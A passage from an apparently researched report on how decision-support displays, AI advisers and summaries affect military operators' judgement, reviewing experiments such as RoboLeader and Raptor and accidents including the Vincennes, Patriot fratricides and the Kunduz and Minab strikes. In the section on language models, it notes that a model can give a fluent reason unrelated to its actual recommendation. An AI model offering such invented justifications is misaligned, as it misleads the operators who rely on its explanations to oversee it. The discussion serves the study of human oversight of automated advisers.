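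In the earlier example of 100 proposed targets, by contrast, the age of the imagery was useful because the staff knew how unreliable old imagery was. Showing the age of information helps only readers who know what it implies. In the convoy task, the messages from command were a much better guide to whether the hazard remained, and showing the age may have drawn attention away from them.

Wright and colleagues also suggest at one point that the extra information overwhelmed people, which is harder to believe because it added only a few characters and overall workload was no higher. On the separate workload scales, the reason-and-age group reported less time pressure and frustration than the reason group. Wright and colleagues interpret the lower time pressure as a possible sign that people had stopped engaging with the task, which would be a different problem from overload.

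The instructions may also help explain the results. Wright and colleagues told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. Someone unsure whether a bomb was still there therefore had a good reason to take the detour, even though the researchers counted it as a mistake. Some of what they call complacency may have been sensible caution. In a real convoy, a needless detour wastes fuel and time, but it does much less harm than driving over a bomb.

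The fullest explanation did have some advantages. People's ability to predict the convoy's situation tended to rise with each added level of explanation, and the reason-and-age group was more aware of its surroundings than the reason group. The reason-and-age group may simply have focused more on the surroundings and less on checking RoboLeader.

### When operators could see both routes

For the second experiment, Wright and colleagues changed the map so that it also showed hazards on the proposed detour. They lengthened the explanations to list the hazards on both routes and how much weight RoboLeader gave to each. The fullest version again included the age of the information.

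This time the explanation made no reliable difference to how much bad advice people accepted. The results are easier to understand when the rejection rates for good and bad advice appear together. The gap between the two rates is a simple measure of discernment, because someone who rejects everything, or nothing, scores zero.

| Share of advice rejected | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
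| Both routes shown: bad advice | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Both routes shown: good advice | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Both routes shown: gap in percentage points | 52 | 53 | 49 |
| Planned route only: gap in percentage points | 39 | 72 | 50 |

People who could see both routes rejected far more advice, both good and bad. Even without an explanation, they rejected 83 per cent of the bad advice, but also nearly a third of the good. Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to the map, which showed one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour, and so gave people more reasons to refuse the detour.

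Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among people given no explanations, those who saw only the planned route accepted 3.25 bad recommendations on average and rejected 0.85 good ones. Those who saw both routes accepted 1.00 bad recommendation and rejected 3.75 good ones. The people who saw both routes made more errors in total (4.75 against 4.10), but they did better if accepting a bad route does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That ratio is the 2.90 extra rejections divided by the 2.25 bad acceptances avoided.

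This comparison is tentative because the two experiments had different participants. It suggests that an operator's own view of the situation can matter as much as the adviser's explanation. Giving a reason helped most when people knew least about the routes. A designer with limited space might do better to show what lies along the detour than to describe at length how the software evaluated it.

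Long explanations may also make operators worse at their other work. In the second experiment, the reason-and-age group spotted an average of 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with 48 in the reason group. The difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In the first experiment, where the messages were much shorter, every group spotted about 45.

In the second experiment, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to rely on machines chose worse routes than the others. The group's 2018 review concludes that explanations hurt these people more than they helped anyone else, and suggests adapting the amount of explanation to the operator. But that analysis divides groups of 20 into smaller ones, so it is better treated as an idea for another experiment than as a basis for design.

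### Whether more explanation is better

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), an early summary by Chen's group, reports that as the interfaces for the ground robot and for IMPACT became more transparent, teams performed better and people calibrated their trust more appropriately. This finding doesn't cover RoboLeader, and the results for the other two interfaces are less uniform than the summary suggests.

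| Experiment | Best performance | Response time | Workload | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Fullest display | No cost | No cost | Rose with explanation |
| IMPACT follow-up | Fullest display, with uncertainty | Longer | No cost | Rose with explanation |
| Boyce and colleagues | No clear winner | Not measured | No difference | Rose only in the middle group |
| Later robot study | All three levels; uncertainty added nothing | Not reported | No difference | Highest with three levels |
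| Wright and colleagues, planned route shown | Reason without age | No difference | No difference | Lowest in the middle group |
| Wright and colleagues, both routes shown | No clear winner | Slightly longer, perhaps by chance | No difference | No difference |

"More explanation" means different things in these rows. Mercado and colleagues added predictions about the plans on offer, which would help anyone compare them, while Wright and colleagues added the age of a report, which people didn't know how to interpret. The results contradict each other only if one assumes that explanation is a single quantity.

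The decision-theory test for summaries also applies here. A detail is worth showing if it would change the best decision and the operator can tell how. A predicted arrival time passes this test when it shows that one vehicle would arrive too late. The age of a fog report fails if the operator doesn't know how quickly fog clears, but it might be the most useful item on the screen for a forecaster on the same staff.

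Other groups have found drawbacks that mostly did not appear in the IMPACT studies. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed operators the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors behind an automated target classifier. The operators classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and their workload rose. The same paper also describes a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen in which displays of a machine-learning program's inner workings helped operators monitor it and made them more willing to accept its results, which is an advantage only when the results are right.

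The experiments support giving operators reasons they can check and predictions that distinguish one option from another. The evidence for showing uncertainty is mixed, since it helped students choose plans in IMPACT but did not help people monitoring the robot, perhaps because they had no choice to make.

### Trust as a misleading measure

In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group given only a reason for the agent's recommendations caught the most errors, trusted the agent least and rated it lowest for usability. The groups given no reason, or a reason and the age of the information behind it, liked the agent better and accepted more of its mistakes.

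A commander who chose a version based on a user survey would therefore have bought one of the two worse ones. Choosing by how often people followed the advice would have been no better. The group without reasons accepted about 80 per cent of all recommendations, the reason-and-age group 77 per cent and the reason group 67 per cent. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, so 67 per cent was almost exactly the right acceptance rate. The best display would have ranked last on how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, which Matei and Reed propose as a partial measure of user trust.

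Trust can rise along with performance, as it did in the IMPACT studies. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust grew with more explanation but did not grow further when the display also showed uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two of the group's studies, warns that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and perceived usability, even though transparency generally improved performance.

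A good display of uncertainty should reduce trust somewhat when the software is unsure. An operator who learns that an arrival time of six minutes could be nine has reason to rely on it less. According to the 2018 review, admitting uncertainty can also build a more useful kind of trust, because the operator learns that the agent can detect its own limits. A single trust score at the end of a session can't distinguish these two effects. A better measure would compare how often people follow the agent when it reports confidence with how often they follow it when it reports doubt.

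### From students and scripts to staffs

The typical participant in these experiments was about 21 and had trained for an hour or two, which may have affected the RoboLeader result in particular. An experienced intelligence analyst knows that a six-hour-old report of a parked lorry means little, while one of a collapsed bridge is probably still accurate. Seeing a report's age might therefore help an analyst and confuse a student. But analysts may also have habits that students lack, such as trusting a familiar system, so professionals wouldn't necessarily do better in every experiment.

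Participants also made decisions under less pressure than they would in a headquarters under attack. RoboLeader made one suggestion at a time, and once the participant had acknowledged it, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. A staff officer might have 20 recommendations waiting while the situation changes, and would have to choose which explanations to read. The displays in these experiments showed explanations automatically, whereas in other experiments people open them on request.

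Participants in the convoy task also couldn't tell RoboLeader that the bomb was gone and ask for a new plan. They could only accept the detour or stay on the planned route. The 2018 review recognised this limitation and extended the model to include communication in both directions. It suggested adding a chat box to the planning simulation, but noted that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could reliably understand ordinary language.

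Large language models now have that ability, so the software used in these experiments is out of date. An operator can ask a current system why it rejected Drone 2, mention the floodlights and get a revised plan. The screen may therefore need to show less explanation at the start, provided the operator thinks of the right question.

A language model can also produce a fluent reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation, as CSET warned, and the earlier experiments didn't test this risk. RoboLeader's explanations were scripted, and each named a hazard that the participant could find on the map. When the advice was bad, the reason was usually out of date or unimportant, not invented. The reasons helped people by directing them to a fact they could check. A false reason could direct them to the wrong fact, so the RoboLeader results offer little reassurance about this risk.

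The method would still work for these systems. Researchers could give officers the same recommendations with a true and relevant reason, a true but unhelpful one, or a plausible false one, and count how many good and bad recommendations they accepted. Some good recommendations would need to come with false reasons, because otherwise officers could succeed by rejecting every recommendation whose reason looked wrong.

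A reliable adviser is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and participants knew that it was fallible, so each had six chances per session to catch an error and a strong incentive to check. If an adviser were wrong only once in 100 recommendations, a participant who saw 18 per session would meet an error about once every five or six sessions, and might have stopped reading the adviser's reasons by then.

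## Experiments on layered displays and on the amount of information

Operators who stop reading an adviser's reasons may also stop opening the layers beneath a summary. Whether layers improve understanding depends partly on whether people open them and partly on what people can do with the detail.

Experiments show fairly clearly that officers know much more about a battle when software adds up the detail and shows the totals beside the map than when they have to open separate reports and do the sums themselves. The evidence for layers that open on request is much weaker and comes almost entirely from people working alone or in pairs.

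### Nine reports were no better than one

In *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*, Laura Marusich and colleagues (2016) tested whether more information helps when all of it is relevant to the decision. In a simple game, 24 civilian employees of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory sent four units across a map of 14 by 14 squares to capture targets they couldn't see. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed in place. Text reports gave its location, but only half of them were right, and the rest were off by one square, horizontally or vertically.

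Each player had one, five or nine reports about each target, depending on the round. The extra reports were valuable because even wrong ones could be combined. If one report puts a target at C7 and another puts it at C9, the target must be at C8. If errors in all four directions are equally likely and the edges of the map have no effect, someone who combined the reports perfectly would name the right square 50 per cent of the time after one report and about 98 per cent after five.

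Players did not capture targets faster when they received more reports. They took an average of 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A computer program that received the same reports at the same moments, and combined them perfectly, became much faster as the number of reports rose from one to five.

The players seem to have lacked the time to combine the old reports while also moving four units. They didn't have to remember the reports, which stayed on the screen. An air planner with a day to rank targets might well have used all nine. Marusich and colleagues expect extra information to help more in simple tasks without time pressure.

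The program's results also suggest that software could help by combining the reports and shading the most likely square on the map. The experiment had no such display. The players needed the facts from all nine reports, but those facts didn't have to come as nine separate reports.

### Sharing everything with a partner

Marusich and colleagues then split the job between two people. In each of 28 pairs of students, one acted as intelligence officer, reading the reports and marking likely locations on a shared map. The other acted as operations officer and moved the units. In some pairs, each partner saw only the information their own job required, while in others both partners saw everything.

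Seeing everything made no reliable difference to how fast the pairs captured targets. On four-point scales, however, those who shared everything gave lower ratings than the others for their own situation awareness (3.04 against 3.32) and their trust in their partner (3.42 against 3.76).

Marusich and colleagues suspect that people used the extra information to second-guess each other. In some pairs that shared everything, the operations officer sent a unit out well before the intelligence officer had marked a location, then waited a long time on other targets. Rounds with this erratic timing were slower. Doing a partner's job as well as one's own may save time on one target but cause delays on several later ones.

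Giving every level of command access to all six of McDermott and Folds's layers could lead to the same second-guessing, although a pair of students differs greatly from an admiral and a drone crew.

The pairs also had to judge their sources. Each target had two reports from a source that was right 90 per cent of the time and two from a source that was right 10 per cent of the time. The experimenters labelled the sources correctly in one round, left the labels off in another and swapped them in a third.

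| Labels on the two sources | Average time to capture a target |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11.2 seconds |
| None | 13.2 seconds |
| Swapped | 17.0 seconds |

The swapped labels clearly slowed players down. The benefit of correct labels was smaller and could be due to chance, perhaps because players without labels could learn from experience which source to believe. A source label is a simple form of provenance and is usually sensible to show, but someone has to keep it up to date. If software marks an informant as reliable and nobody revises the mark after two bad reports, the staff might be better off with no mark.

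### Whether people notice

The students who shared everything sensed that something was harder, even though their performance hadn't clearly suffered. The swapped labels also lowered people's ratings of their own awareness, but Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that people who know more about a situation do not always think they know more. Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, compared what 19 fire commanders knew about an incident with what they thought they knew, and found no correlation. With so few people, only a correlation above about 0.46 would have been statistically significant, so a modest one could have gone undetected, though a strong one probably would not have.

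Asking operators whether a display gives them enough information is a poor way to find out. Asking them questions about the situation and checking their answers is better, and the most informative trial of a military display used this method.

### Raptor against a conventional display

In 2009 Hall tested Raptor, the Army researchers' ecological display, with 16 U.S. Army officers, 15 of whom had combat experience in Iraq or Afghanistan. Eight officers used Raptor, and the other eight used a display modelled on FBCB2, the Army's existing map and messaging system. Each officer played a battalion commander in two 25-minute scenarios, an attack and a raid.

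Hall made sure both groups had equivalent information, but Raptor presented it more conveniently. To find how much fuel the battalion had left, an officer with the conventional display opened a report from each company, noted the figure and added up the total. The report windows could cover the map, and some officers made tables on notepaper to keep track. Raptor showed the battalion's fuel as a bar that shrank as vehicles used it, with the companies' bars nearby.

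Hall stopped the simulation three times in each scenario and asked the officers for a situation report with 22 items. The officers also had to answer four questions about critical information as events unfolded, and choose one of three courses of action when the battalion reached a decision point.

| Measure (averages) | Conventional display | Raptor |
|---|---|---|
| Situation report, items correct out of 22 | 11.9 | 21.5 |
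| Time to complete the report | 363 seconds | 198 seconds |
| Critical questions correct out of 4 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Time to answer a critical question | 108 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Times the officer looked at the written order, per scenario | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Time to choose a course of action | 94 seconds | 81 seconds |

Only the last difference could easily be due to chance. The published account, *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (Hall, Shattuck and Bennett, 2012), also reports reliable advantages on six of seven measures. These effects are very large for a study of displays, and the participants were experienced officers rather than students.

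Hall also asked the officers how accurate they thought their situation reports were. Those with Raptor estimated 94 per cent and scored 98. Those with the conventional display got little more than half the items right but believed they had done considerably better. Hall added this question late and doesn't try to explain the answers. One possible reason for the overestimate is that an officer who has filled in a table from several reports sees a full table but doesn't see the report that arrived afterwards.

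### Why Raptor did better

Raptor differed from the conventional display in many ways, so the result can't be confidently credited to showing several levels of abstraction at once, as the theory behind ecological displays recommends. Raptor also used graphics where the other display used text, did the arithmetic, showed the plan beside events, and kept the map visible. A plain table of the companies' combined fuel might have closed much of the gap between the two displays.

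Hall describes an earlier experiment that gives the theory some separate support by comparing an enhanced version of Raptor with a reduced one. Officers who used the enhanced version referred to the mission plan 52 times, compared with 26 times for those who used the reduced version, so the fuller display may have helped them think about purposes as well as positions.

Raptor's method of aggregation also helped. Each unit on the map takes the colour of its scarcest resource. In Hall's example, a battalion has all its vehicles and people, 84 per cent of its ammunition and 69 per cent of its fuel, so its symbol is red. Averaging the four figures would have given 88 per cent, which the Army's colour scheme shows as green. Both symbols summarise the same four numbers and take up the same space on the screen, but only the red one prompts the commander to look for the problem.

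Taking the worst figure also has a drawback. In a long battle most units will run short of something, and a map on which every symbol is red doesn't help anyone choose where to look first. Still, it's a good default when a shortage of one thing, such as fuel, can stop the whole unit.

Raptor clearly improved what the officers knew, but it is still uncertain whether it would have improved their decisions. Every officer chose a correct course of action, whichever display they had, and in the raid the officers with the conventional display chose faster than the Raptor users. Hall suggests that the faster group recognised the kind of operation from their own deployments and had made up their minds early. Each scenario contained only one such decision, and the officers had studied the criteria beforehand, so the test was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

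Hall's experiment has two more limits that matter for layered displays. Raptor normally lets a commander click on a company's map symbol and replace it with its three platoons, but Hall fixed the symbols at company level to keep the scenarios comparable. The officers therefore couldn't use the feature that most resembles opening a layer on a map. Hall also didn't test what happens when a total is wrong. An officer who sees only the fuel bar might miss an absurd figure for one company that they might have noticed while filling in a fuel table by hand.

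### Detail on request

The count of visits to the written order is one of the few available measures of how often military users open a lower layer, but it is easy to misinterpret. The officers with Raptor hardly ever looked at the order, and they understood the situation far better than those who looked at it six times per scenario. They needed it less because the screen already showed each unit's tasks and purposes.

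Experts may also need less information. Drews, Siebeneck and Cova (2015) had incident commanders recommend how to protect the public in simulated wildfires, with no time limit on looking up information. The more expert commanders looked up less, and their recommendations were no worse. A commander who doesn't open the lower layers of a display may therefore be careless, or may know which layers matter.

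Choosing what information to see can burden beginners. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Everyone saw the expected temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, or one or both ends of the range in which the temperature would probably fall. One group could ask for any or all of these, and did worse than the people who were given one kind of extra information. Most of the group asked for several kinds, although many became more selective as they learned what was useful.

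In this case a designer could have chosen the information for them. If salting costs 1,000 dollars and an icy, untreated road costs 5,000, the town should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 per cent. Someone who knows that chance doesn't need the temperature range to make this decision, so offering the rest on request only gave people more to consider.

Few decisions in war are so clear-cut, and a staff will sometimes need the detail. Much of what designers believe about revealing it gradually comes from civilian software. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2020) studied a program that judged the emotional tone of people's writing. Users expected to prefer a version that showed how it worked, but changed their minds after trying it. Seeing the workings helped them form an idea of how the program operated, but also exposed mistakes that lowered their opinion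 of its accuracy. Springer and Whittaker concluded that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, which hides possible errors while they learn.

That advice may be reasonable for a program that comments on a diary, but it would be dangerous for one that identifies vehicles, because the main reason to have lower layers is to expose mistakes. A military designer can borrow progressive disclosure, but should be wary of evidence that it makes users happier.

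The timing of advice may matter more than the amount shown. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These extra steps made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. Similarly, the RoboLeader group that caught the most mistakes trusted its adviser least.

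Asking for a first judgement would suit an intelligence analyst who has an hour to study an image. It would suit a console crew much less, since a crew with seven minutes can't identify every object twice. The crew could perhaps do so for the few objects they might fire on.

### How often, and when

For a commander, the useful figure is how many errors the lower layers actually catch. That number is the product of three others:

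errors caught = wrong summaries × share of those that the operator opens × chance of recognising the error.

Suppose an officer receives 100 summaries, of which 10 are wrong, and opens 20 without knowing which to suspect. On average, two of those 20 will be wrong. If the officer recognises an error half the time, he or she will catch one of the ten errors. Opening 40 summaries instead would catch one more, but would mean reading 20 more pages. If a warning led the officer to open 20 summaries that included eight of the wrong ones, he or she would catch four errors with no extra reading.

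The second figure is therefore the one to measure, but none of the military trials described here reports it. Hall counted how often officers opened the order but planted no false summaries that they could have caught by reading it. Click logs from a system in use would not be enough either, unless someone later established which summaries had been wrong.

### Uncertainty on a shared map

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes an experiment with two designs for showing the uncertainty of target-recognition software on a shared map. One design printed the probabilities for each target's identity in a permanent label. The other put them in a second layer, showing a dot beside the target and revealing the probabilities when the user held the cursor over it.

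The permanent labels gave users the best situation awareness. The paper attributes part of this advantage to users reading all the relevant probabilities without having to hover. The evidence is slight because the study had only a few participants and two designs, but it is still worrying for anyone who plans to put an important fact in layer 4. Hovering takes a second and doesn't require users to know where to look, yet it seems to have put the display that relied on it at a disadvantage.

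Permanent labels work best when there are few targets. A map with 300 labelled tracks would be unreadable, so the software would have to leave most of the labels off. It could keep those most relevant to the commander's decision. If a commander will act on any identification above 85 per cent, a target at 80 per cent needs a number, but targets at 99 or 3 per cent hardly do. The commander would have to tell the software the threshold.

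Software can also hide whole tracks when the operator is busy. In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) worked with the Swedish company Saab to test such a filter for radar operators. Under a light workload, operators performed about equally well with and without the filter, but felt more in control without it. Under a heavy workload, they performed better, understood the situation better and felt more in control with the filter.

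These results favour a filter that operates only when the operator needs it. But the experiment did not involve AI, since Hallenberg and Palmgren decided by hand what the filter should do. It shows how much a sensible filter might help, but not how operators would cope with one that hid the wrong aircraft. Such an error would be most dangerous under a heavy workload, when the filter is most useful and the operator has the least time to consider what is missing.

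### Answers with links to their sources

Language models have led to a new form of layered presentation, a short answer with links to the documents behind it. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system like this for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance images. It runs on a laptop with no internet connection. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 most similar passages in the manuals, rescores them more carefully and passes at most five to the language model. The answer cites the passages it draws on.

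In a pilot study, four analysts took a ten-question test on the subject of the manual, looking up answers by hand, and averaged 26.5 minutes. The system matched their score of eight out of ten in 7.1 minutes. The analysts also wrote a report on a target without AI and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests they would welcome handing over some of that work.

But none of the analysts used the system. The pilot compared people with software, so it could not show whether people would follow the links or catch the two answers in ten that were wrong. Dantas and colleagues describe the pilot as a baseline and plan a trial in which analysts use the software. Their results will be more useful if they record which links the analysts open for wrong answers separately from those they open for right ones.

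Links of this kind are also limited because they lead only to the passages the model received, not to those the software left out. Suppose an officer asks such a system whether a drone can search the north-west corner of the minefield near Iran. The software gives the model five passages on mines and sensors but leaves out the altitude rule, which ranked sixth. The model replies that the drone can do it and cites all five passages accurately. An officer who opened every link would find that each one supported the answer, but would not see the altitude rule.

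Checking for omissions therefore needs a different tool from checking for errors. The software could list the passages it considered and rejected, which in this design would be 15 or more. A better method for rules of engagement is to exempt them from this selection and compare every proposed action with every rule that applies to the area.

### From one operator to a chain of command

In the experiments so far, no more than two people have shared a display. Several levels of command are harder to study, and the experiments that come closest have mostly varied the orders or communications rather than the layers.

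In *Command Style and Team Performance in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Clancy, Elliot and colleagues, 2003), teams of one leader and two subordinates fought a simulated forest fire. In some teams the leader ordered specific actions, and in others the leader stated intentions and let the subordinates decide how to carry them out. The teams that worked from intentions did markedly better. They spread the mental work more evenly and made better use of what the subordinates could see.

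This is good evidence that a more abstract message can be more useful when the recipient has the local detail. A subordinate told to "protect the village", for example, can look at the fire. It doesn't follow that summaries work equally well in the other direction, because a leader told "the village is safe" can't look at the fire.

ELICIT, a widely used experimental game, allows a closer study of how a group is structured. Each player receives some of the facts about a fictional terrorist attack, and the players must share them to work out what is going to happen. Ockerman explains that a group normally has an hour to solve a single problem. Ockerman's version adds time pressure and several overlapping problems to make the commander's work more like work in a real operations centre.

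Researchers have used ELICIT to compare hierarchies, in which facts travel through team leaders, with flatter groups whose members can share with anyone. These comparisons are informative about who should talk to whom, but much less so about layers, because every fact in the game is a short statement of the same kind. A leader may have more facts than a team member, but not a more abstract account of the same events.

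In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016) studied the email of a U.S. Army division and two of its brigades during a two-week exercise. People who sent more email tended to have poorer situation awareness. Writing messages may have taken up their time, or confused people may have written more of them. Either way, the finding counts against the assumption that a staff that shares more will understand more. Leanne Rees, a defence scientist who observed Australian Army headquarters from 1992 to 2016, similarly found that digital headquarters were in many respects no more effective than earlier ones.

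None of these studies gave a brigade, a battalion and a company different layers of the same material and then measured what each understood. The case for layered presentation in a chain of command depends on such a trial. Each team would have three officers, one at each level, working on one mission with a hidden conflict such as the altitude rule. In half the teams, each officer would see only the layer written for their level. In the other half, each officer would start with that layer but could open all the others.

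The researchers would record whether the team approved the faulty plan, who opened which layers, and how closely each subordinate's response to a surprise matched the commander's intent. They should also count how often the senior officer overruled a junior one on a matter of detail, because access to every layer could both improve decisions and increase meddling.

Such trials may be rare partly because they need so many officers. If half the teams with fixed layers approved the faulty plan, and opening the layers reduced that to a quarter, researchers would need about 58 teams in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is 348 officers, each for perhaps half a day. Giving every team several missions would reduce the number, but only the first mission would be a fair test, because officers who had encountered one hidden conflict would look for the next.

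## Accidents in which displays, summaries or descriptions misled

People in the chain of command have also acted on inaccurate pictures of the situation in real operations. Investigators have sometimes had both the machine's recordings and testimony from the people who used it.

Two kinds of failure can look alike in hindsight. In some accidents, a decisive fact was in the system but never reached the person making the decision. A better display, summary or link between databases could have supplied this missing detail. In other accidents, somebody received the fact but set it aside, out of haste, habit or a belief that it didn't matter. Overriding detail in this way is a failure of judgement or command rather than a display problem.

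### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The plane had taken off for Dubai about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared.

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the American military's inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's own data tapes. They show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and was at about 12,000 feet when the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired. His crew had been reporting an aircraft at about 7,800 feet, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

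The ship's computers therefore had the right altitude all along. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, but they did not show its altitude. An operator had to select the track and read the altitude on a small text display. The display gave only the current figure, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The operators were doing this while the ship heeled over in a hard turn and fired at the boats.

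Rogers received the result as a very short spoken summary. He most needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and his crew told him it was descending when it was climbing.

Fogarty's explanation was mainly psychological. An operator had picked up a military transponder code and attributed it to the approaching airliner. The code probably came from a military aircraft at the airport the airliner had left, because the operator had not moved the equipment's range setting to follow the airliner. From then on, Fogarty concluded, some of the crew expected an F-14 fighter and unconsciously made the data fit an attack.

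Later analysts have suggested a simpler explanation for the false altitude. The data link between American ships had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number was then reassigned to a distant military aircraft. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the military aircraft's altitude. This fits the reports of a descent, but nobody has proved that anyone made this mistake.

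Fogarty judged that the combat system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This partly clears the equipment, but the design made busy people track the trend in altitude from memory. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings but asked for more work on the displays, so that a captain could pick out vital data without looking back and forth between them.

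The inquiry named other causes too. The ship was in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of Iranian fighters, and the airliner's crew did not answer repeated warnings, some of them on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. Fogarty also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over the fighting.

Rogers's display lacked detail because it did not show that the aircraft was climbing. An arrow beside the symbol would have shown this. The operators' error is harder to classify, since the correct altitude was available on their own consoles.

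### A symbol for a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members.

In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published an accident summary describing what the battery's crew saw. The radar was tracking an object's position, speed and flight path. Software compared these with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and found a match. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

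The symbol did not show how easily an aircraft could meet the criteria, which were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq might have. It also did not show that the classification was provisional. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

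The ministry listed several other causes. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning the aircrew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had no direct link to a headquarters that could see more of the sky. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms.

Patriot crews were involved in two more incidents within days. An American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft, and on 2 April a battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The board criticised the poor performance of the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, the weak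 links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The board counted about 41,000 aircraft sorties in the campaign. If only one friendly sortie in 10,000 met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the symbol would have appeared for about four friendly aircraft. If Iraq fired no such missiles, every one of those symbols would have been false, however well the software recognised real missiles. A crew can't work this out from the symbol alone. They would need to know how often it had been wrong so far and whether the enemy had any anti-radiation missiles, and both details were missing.

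### A description in place of coordinates

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking an Afghan intelligence agency building that Taliban fighters had captured, about 400 metres from the hospital.

U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the region, released its investigation in April 2016. The crew had received the right coordinates for the captured building and entered them correctly. But they had moved to a wider orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and from that distance the coordinates directed their sensors to an open field. They looked for a building nearby and asked for a description of the target. Afghan soldiers described a large building in a walled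 compound with an arched gate. An American controller on the ground, who could see neither building, passed on this description, which matched the hospital.

The description fitted at least two buildings, so it could not single out the target. Like Lord Raglan's phrase "the guns", it seemed perfectly clear to people who had only one possible target in mind.

When the gunship later moved closer, the same coordinates correctly directed its sensors to the intelligence building. The crew overrode the coordinates and kept the hospital as its target because the hospital matched the description.

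The crew also lacked the American no-strike list, which included the hospital. They had taken off early to answer an urgent call, and the aircraft's data link then failed, so headquarters couldn't send the list. Shortly before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of the building they were about to attack to a headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the list, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. In McDermott and Folds's mine-clearing story, the altitude rule is similarly not checked against the map.

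CENTCOM also blamed fatigue, the pace of operations, and decisions by the ground commander and the crew that broke the rules of engagement. About 12 minutes into the attack, the charity telephoned to say that its hospital was under fire. Military staff took about 17 more minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. A good map display might have shortened that delay, but it would not have made an exhausted crew go back to using the coordinates.

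### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, a figure CNN's Zachary Cohen cites without endorsing in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people died, according to Newswav's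 *Old intelligence and AI?*. The Airwars figure is the easiest to check because its researchers reconstructed family trees to identify victims by name.

In March, a U.S. official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not published the results. Most of what is public about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have been protecting themselves or their agencies, which makes it weaker evidence than Fogarty's tapes.

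### What the targeting database lacked

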